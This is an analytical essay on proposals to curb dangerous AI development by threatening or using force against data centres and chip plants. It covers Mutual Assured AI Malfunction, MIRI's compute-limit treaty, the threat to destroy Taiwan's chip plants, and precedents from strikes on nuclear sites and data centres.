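A government that can't switch off a chip remotely could still bomb the data centre that houses it. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Since then, several researchers have worked out how states might use force to limit computing power. Most want to stop any country from building dangerously powerful AI, which is a much broader aim than keeping Nvidia's chips out of China.

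### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system. Losing control would put everyone at risk, while keeping it could let the state invent weapons its rivals couldn't match. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not make the attempt. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction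 of the Cold War.

They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made research only ten times faster, they would do a decade's work in a year, and a rival a few months behind might never catch up.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder, from spying to open conflict. The right-hand column applies the distinction between denial and punishment to each step.

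| Step | Target | Denial or punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | The developer's staff, communications and buildings | Neither, though it prepares for both |
| Covert sabotage | Training runs and chips | Denial |
| Open cyberattack | Data centres and their power supply | Denial |
| Physical attack | Data centres and their power plants | Mainly denial |
| Wider hostilities | Many data centres, or assets unrelated to AI | Denial against data centres, punishment against other assets |

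They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that a cyberattack doesn't start a war by mistake. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and using inspections to tell ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. They favour strict controls on chip smuggling too, because the threat of sabotage can't be relied on to restrain a reckless regime or a terrorist group.

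They also want states to agree not to protect their data centres too well. Burying a large one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it.

### From disabling a project to hurting a country

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) places the change from denial to punishment at the top of the ladder, where a state threatens assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues had already suggested that rivals could threaten other assets to stop a buried data centre project before it opened.

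MIRI thinks MAIM would have to rely on these wider threats, because sabotage only delays a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In war games about AI, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides but didn't stop them.

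Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and every six months an attack destroys two months' worth. The developer gains four months of progress in every six, so the project takes about 36 months. Stopping it completely would require each attack to destroy all the work done since the last one. The attacker has to keep repeating the attacks, as with the German oil plants.

Delay can be valuable to the attacker, but it gives the developer little reason to quit. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in March 2025 that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. The state may therefore prefer to carry on and hope to escape attack. This is another case where a violator loses little by trying, and the obvious solution is to add a penalty for the attempt.

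Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The threat of sabotage would make that state spend money on protection instead of research, and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. If it refused every demand for inspection and fortified its data centres, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it gives much weaker support to the original claim that states would hold back because they expected sabotage.

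### Where to draw the line, and how to see it

A threat to attack needs a clear trigger. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. MIRI adds that developers themselves can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they often improve a model after its main training is over. If the trigger were fully automated research, it would come very late, perhaps too late for anyone to respond.

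Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research is a usable line because most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on essential services could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how severe the attack would have to be.

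The comparison is only partly convincing, because few governments have an everyday reason to come close to shutting down America's power grid, while AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate a little more of their research each year. A vague threat would have to deter companies from doing what they regard as normal business.

Even with an agreed line, a foreign government would have to know when a developer crossed it, a difficulty discussed in AI Frontiers' commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack over a violation it can't see, and it needs inspections to see violations. MIRI thinks the only way out may be to use a different threat to get the inspections, which would again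 rely on punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. States already spy on each other, so they could begin with what they learn that way and add inspections later. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rival projects easier to see. But a government with poor information may be more likely to attack by mistake if it has promised to act.

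### Dispersed computing and repeated attacks

Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild a data centre, or move the work elsewhere and spread it over several sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large, hot and visible data centres. They say that most AI laboratories have poor security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They think fixing all these weaknesses would take a developer a long time and slow its research.

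Their reply is strongest for the training of the largest models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a small cluster can run the finished model. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. An attack during training can therefore deny a state the model, but an attack a month after training may destroy only one of many copies.

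### Escalation

A state might also retaliate for the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American nuclear policy document, which they read as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and so not carry out their threat. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues instead fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so nervously that it attacks too soon.

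*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to compare the two kinds of standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worth trying only if the prize is greater than:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, D is the damage if the strike fails, and I is the loss from attempting it. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 when π is 0.5, and 9,100 when π is 0.1. A state can therefore make itself safer by protecting its own weapons, which lowers π for its enemy.

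In the model, a state that waits during an AI race has no such protection. It may end up under its rival's control, or suffer along with everyone else if the rival loses control of its system. MAIM would make waiting safer, but only for a state confident that it could disable its rival's project in time.

Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful, because MAIM is meant to stop a project early, not to retaliate. For the same reason, they say, it doesn't matter whether the victim knows who sabotaged its project. That is true of denial, since sabotage can ruin a training run whoever carries it out. But a developer that blames faulty software for the failure won't learn that it has exceeded anyone's limit.

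Mazarr would rather the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect and disperse their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for a more resilient AI industry. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want data centres to stay vulnerable. They compare data centres to the cities that a 1972 treaty left open to missiles by limiting missile defences, while Mazarr treats them more like the weapons that each side protected.

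In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Mueller writes that a state might prevent attacks on its AI industry by protecting its data centres, threatening retaliation or reassuring its rivals. He warns that protection may not deter attacks that cost almost nothing, such as some cyberattacks. A threat of retaliation is also weak against an attacker that expects to stay hidden.

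### How much is at stake

The argument for MAIM depends on superintelligence giving one state power over the others. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, doubts that it would. A country with nuclear weapons can hide them, move them and use decoys, and no attacker could rehearse destroying them all. If he is right, China would have much less reason to risk war over an American data centre.

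*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a darker view, because AI might help a state find its enemy's submarines and missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think even a small lead could grow quickly once AI did the research. Nobody can settle the question by experiment, but deterrence depends mostly on what leaders believe. Mazarr notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat.

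### An international limit backed by force

MIRI's own proposal would set the limit much earlier, by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require inspectors to approve runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored data centre.

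A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed would need about five years to reach the banned total. A hidden cluster of 200 would need about five months, and its 25 servers would fit in an ordinary commercial building. The coalition would have to enforce the limit mainly by finding chips, because it can't bomb a cluster it hasn't found.

The coalition would begin with sanctions and other ordinary pressure on countries that refused to take part, and would use targeted airstrikes only as a last resort. A strike on a forbidden data centre would be denial, while the sanctions would be punishment.

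MIRI and Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a treaty would fail without the threat of force, so their dispute is largely about timing. Hendrycks and colleagues would let countries continue developing AI until a project looked dangerous. MIRI would act while developers still needed large numbers of chips from a few factories, because chips and factories are easier to observe than a model's abilities.

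Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI projects would probably also be willing to use force against a violator. This is plausible if the violator is a small country, but much less so if it is China or the United States. International law is another obstacle, because the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and China and the United States can each veto a resolution. Mueller notes that striking first to forestall an imminent attack may be legal, but striking to prevent a more distant danger usually isn't.

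Barnett wants governments to discourage chip sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead, so that chips stay where inspectors can find them and enforcement remains possible. BIS's November 2026 rule, which aims to stop China from using the chips, makes such renting harder for Chinese companies.

### Threatening Taiwan's chip plants

The threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants is instead meant to prevent an invasion. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed it in "Broken Nest" (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. They thought the United States could no longer count on defeating a Chinese attack on Taiwan. They suggested that Taiwan prepare to evacuate the engineers and threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, perhaps with an automatic system. China would then capture an island without its most valuable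 industry, and Chinese manufacturers would lose a major source of chips during the war.

McKinney and Harris presented the plan to destroy Taiwan's chip factories as punishment, which is mostly right. It also involves some denial, because China could still win the island but would not get the factories. In Pape's equation, this slightly reduces B, the benefit of winning, which he had treated as fixed. If Beijing values Taiwan at 100 and the factories account for 5 of that, destroying them leaves 95. The plan has a larger effect on C, the costs, because Chinese industry would lose chips it now buys.

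Export controls weaken this threat, because a Chinese company that already cannot buy from TSMC loses no further supply if TSMC's factories are destroyed. The more fully the United States denies China these chips in peacetime, the less supply it can threaten to cut off in a war.

Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's chip plants. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, who then headed Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that there was no need to blow up TSMC, because it couldn't keep producing without foreign equipment such as ASML's machines. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had said much the same about an invasion. In May 2023, after an American congressman publicly raised the idea, Taiwan's defence minister said its armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities.

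Chen's argument suggests that denying supply would not require bombing the plants. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. The threat of bombing might still work as punishment, but carrying it out would also hurt Taiwan and its customers. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, estimated the damage to the world economy at $2 trillion in the first year.

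Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, which was founded in 1987. Leaders prepared to fight the United States for the island would probably accept a chip shortage too. If Taiwan's people came to believe that the United States, their main ally, planned to destroy their largest company, they might be less willing to join it in resisting an invasion.

### What happened after attacks on nuclear sites

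Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for using force against a dangerous technology. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid ended Iraq's work there, but Iraq then started a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium, which employed thousands of people by the Gulf War of 1991. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources for a 2011 study, found that the earlier programme had lacked direction and that the attack increased Saddam Hussein's determination to build a bomb.

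Syria responded differently. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria's eastern desert in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Syria had depended heavily on North Korean help, and it fell into civil war four years later, so its response may be weak evidence of how a richer and more stable country would respond.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines when states attacked nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. It found that attacks were more likely when two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies were far apart, and when the country seeking the weapons was highly autocratic. This supports Hendrycks's view that frightened states consider force, but the findings don't show whether attacks work. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s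 and decided against it.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in on 22 June with America's largest conventional bombs. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early American intelligence report, leaked to the press, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was closer to two years. The estimates differed partly because nobody could inspect the underground halls.

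Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. The United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign on 28 February 2026. In March, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that about 200 kilograms were probably still in tunnels at Isfahan.

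The strikes destroyed equipment that Iran would need years to replace, but they did not give the attackers control of the uranium, and they left inspectors knowing less than before. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran, but the inspectors' loss of knowledge counts against their hope that threats of sabotage will lead to openness. The case is also a worrying precedent for AI, because AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied.

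Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, so these cases provide little evidence of how China or the United States would respond to an attack on its data centres.

### Data centres hit in war

Iran's retaliation in 2026 damaged commercial data centres. On 1 March, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, reported that objects had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. It later said that drones had hit two of its facilities there and that a strike near one in Bahrain had also caused damage. According to AWS, the attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

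AWS divides each region into separate groups of data centres so that customers' services can keep running if one group fails. The attacks badly disrupted two of the three groups in the Emirates at once. Banks, a delivery app and other businesses reported problems. AWS warned that recovery would be prolonged and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Some services returned within days, but disruption continued for weeks. Reuters reported another interruption in Bahrain later in March, after drone activity.

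The political effect seems to have been small. American and Israeli aircraft kept bombing Iran, and no government is known to have changed its policy on AI because of the damage. The drones were part of a much wider attack on American bases, ports and energy sites in the Gulf, so any concession would have been hard to attribute to the strikes on data centres.

Microsoft reported that a Russian cruise missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. A week before the invasion, Ukraine had changed its law to let the government store data with commercial cloud companies, and it moved many records to data centres elsewhere in Europe. The government kept working after the missile destroyed the building.

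### How the targets compare

No government is known to have attacked a data centre or chip plant to enforce a limit on computing power. The closest cases had different targets or aims, and the differences between targets affect what an attack could achieve.

| | Advanced chip plants | AI data centres | Nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Very high, mostly in Taiwan | Largest sites few, smaller ones numerous | High, usually a few key sites per country |
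| Time to recover | Months after a fire, years if destroyed | Days to move some work, months to rebuild | Years for major equipment |
| Civilian use | Phones, cars and most other electronics | Banking, shops and public services | Power or research at some sites, little at others |
| Ease of concealment | Very difficult | Difficult for large sites, easy for small clusters | Possible underground |

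Chip plants look like the best target if the aim is denial. In March 2021 a fire damaged a small part of a factory belonging to Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars. The company took about a month to restart production there and about three months to regain its former capacity. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took more than three years from the start of construction to full production, even with the company's experience and American subsidies. A destroyed plant in Taiwan could take longer to replace, because its suppliers and engineers might also be gone.

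An attack on TSMC would cut off every country, including the attacker, from the chips it makes. A state that wanted to limit only China's computing power would have to hit factories in China, such as SMIC's. That would not affect the chips China already had. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing so fast that a country that received no new chips for a year would have less than half of what it needed to keep pace. Its developers would fall behind, but they could still train the kind of model they were training before the attack.
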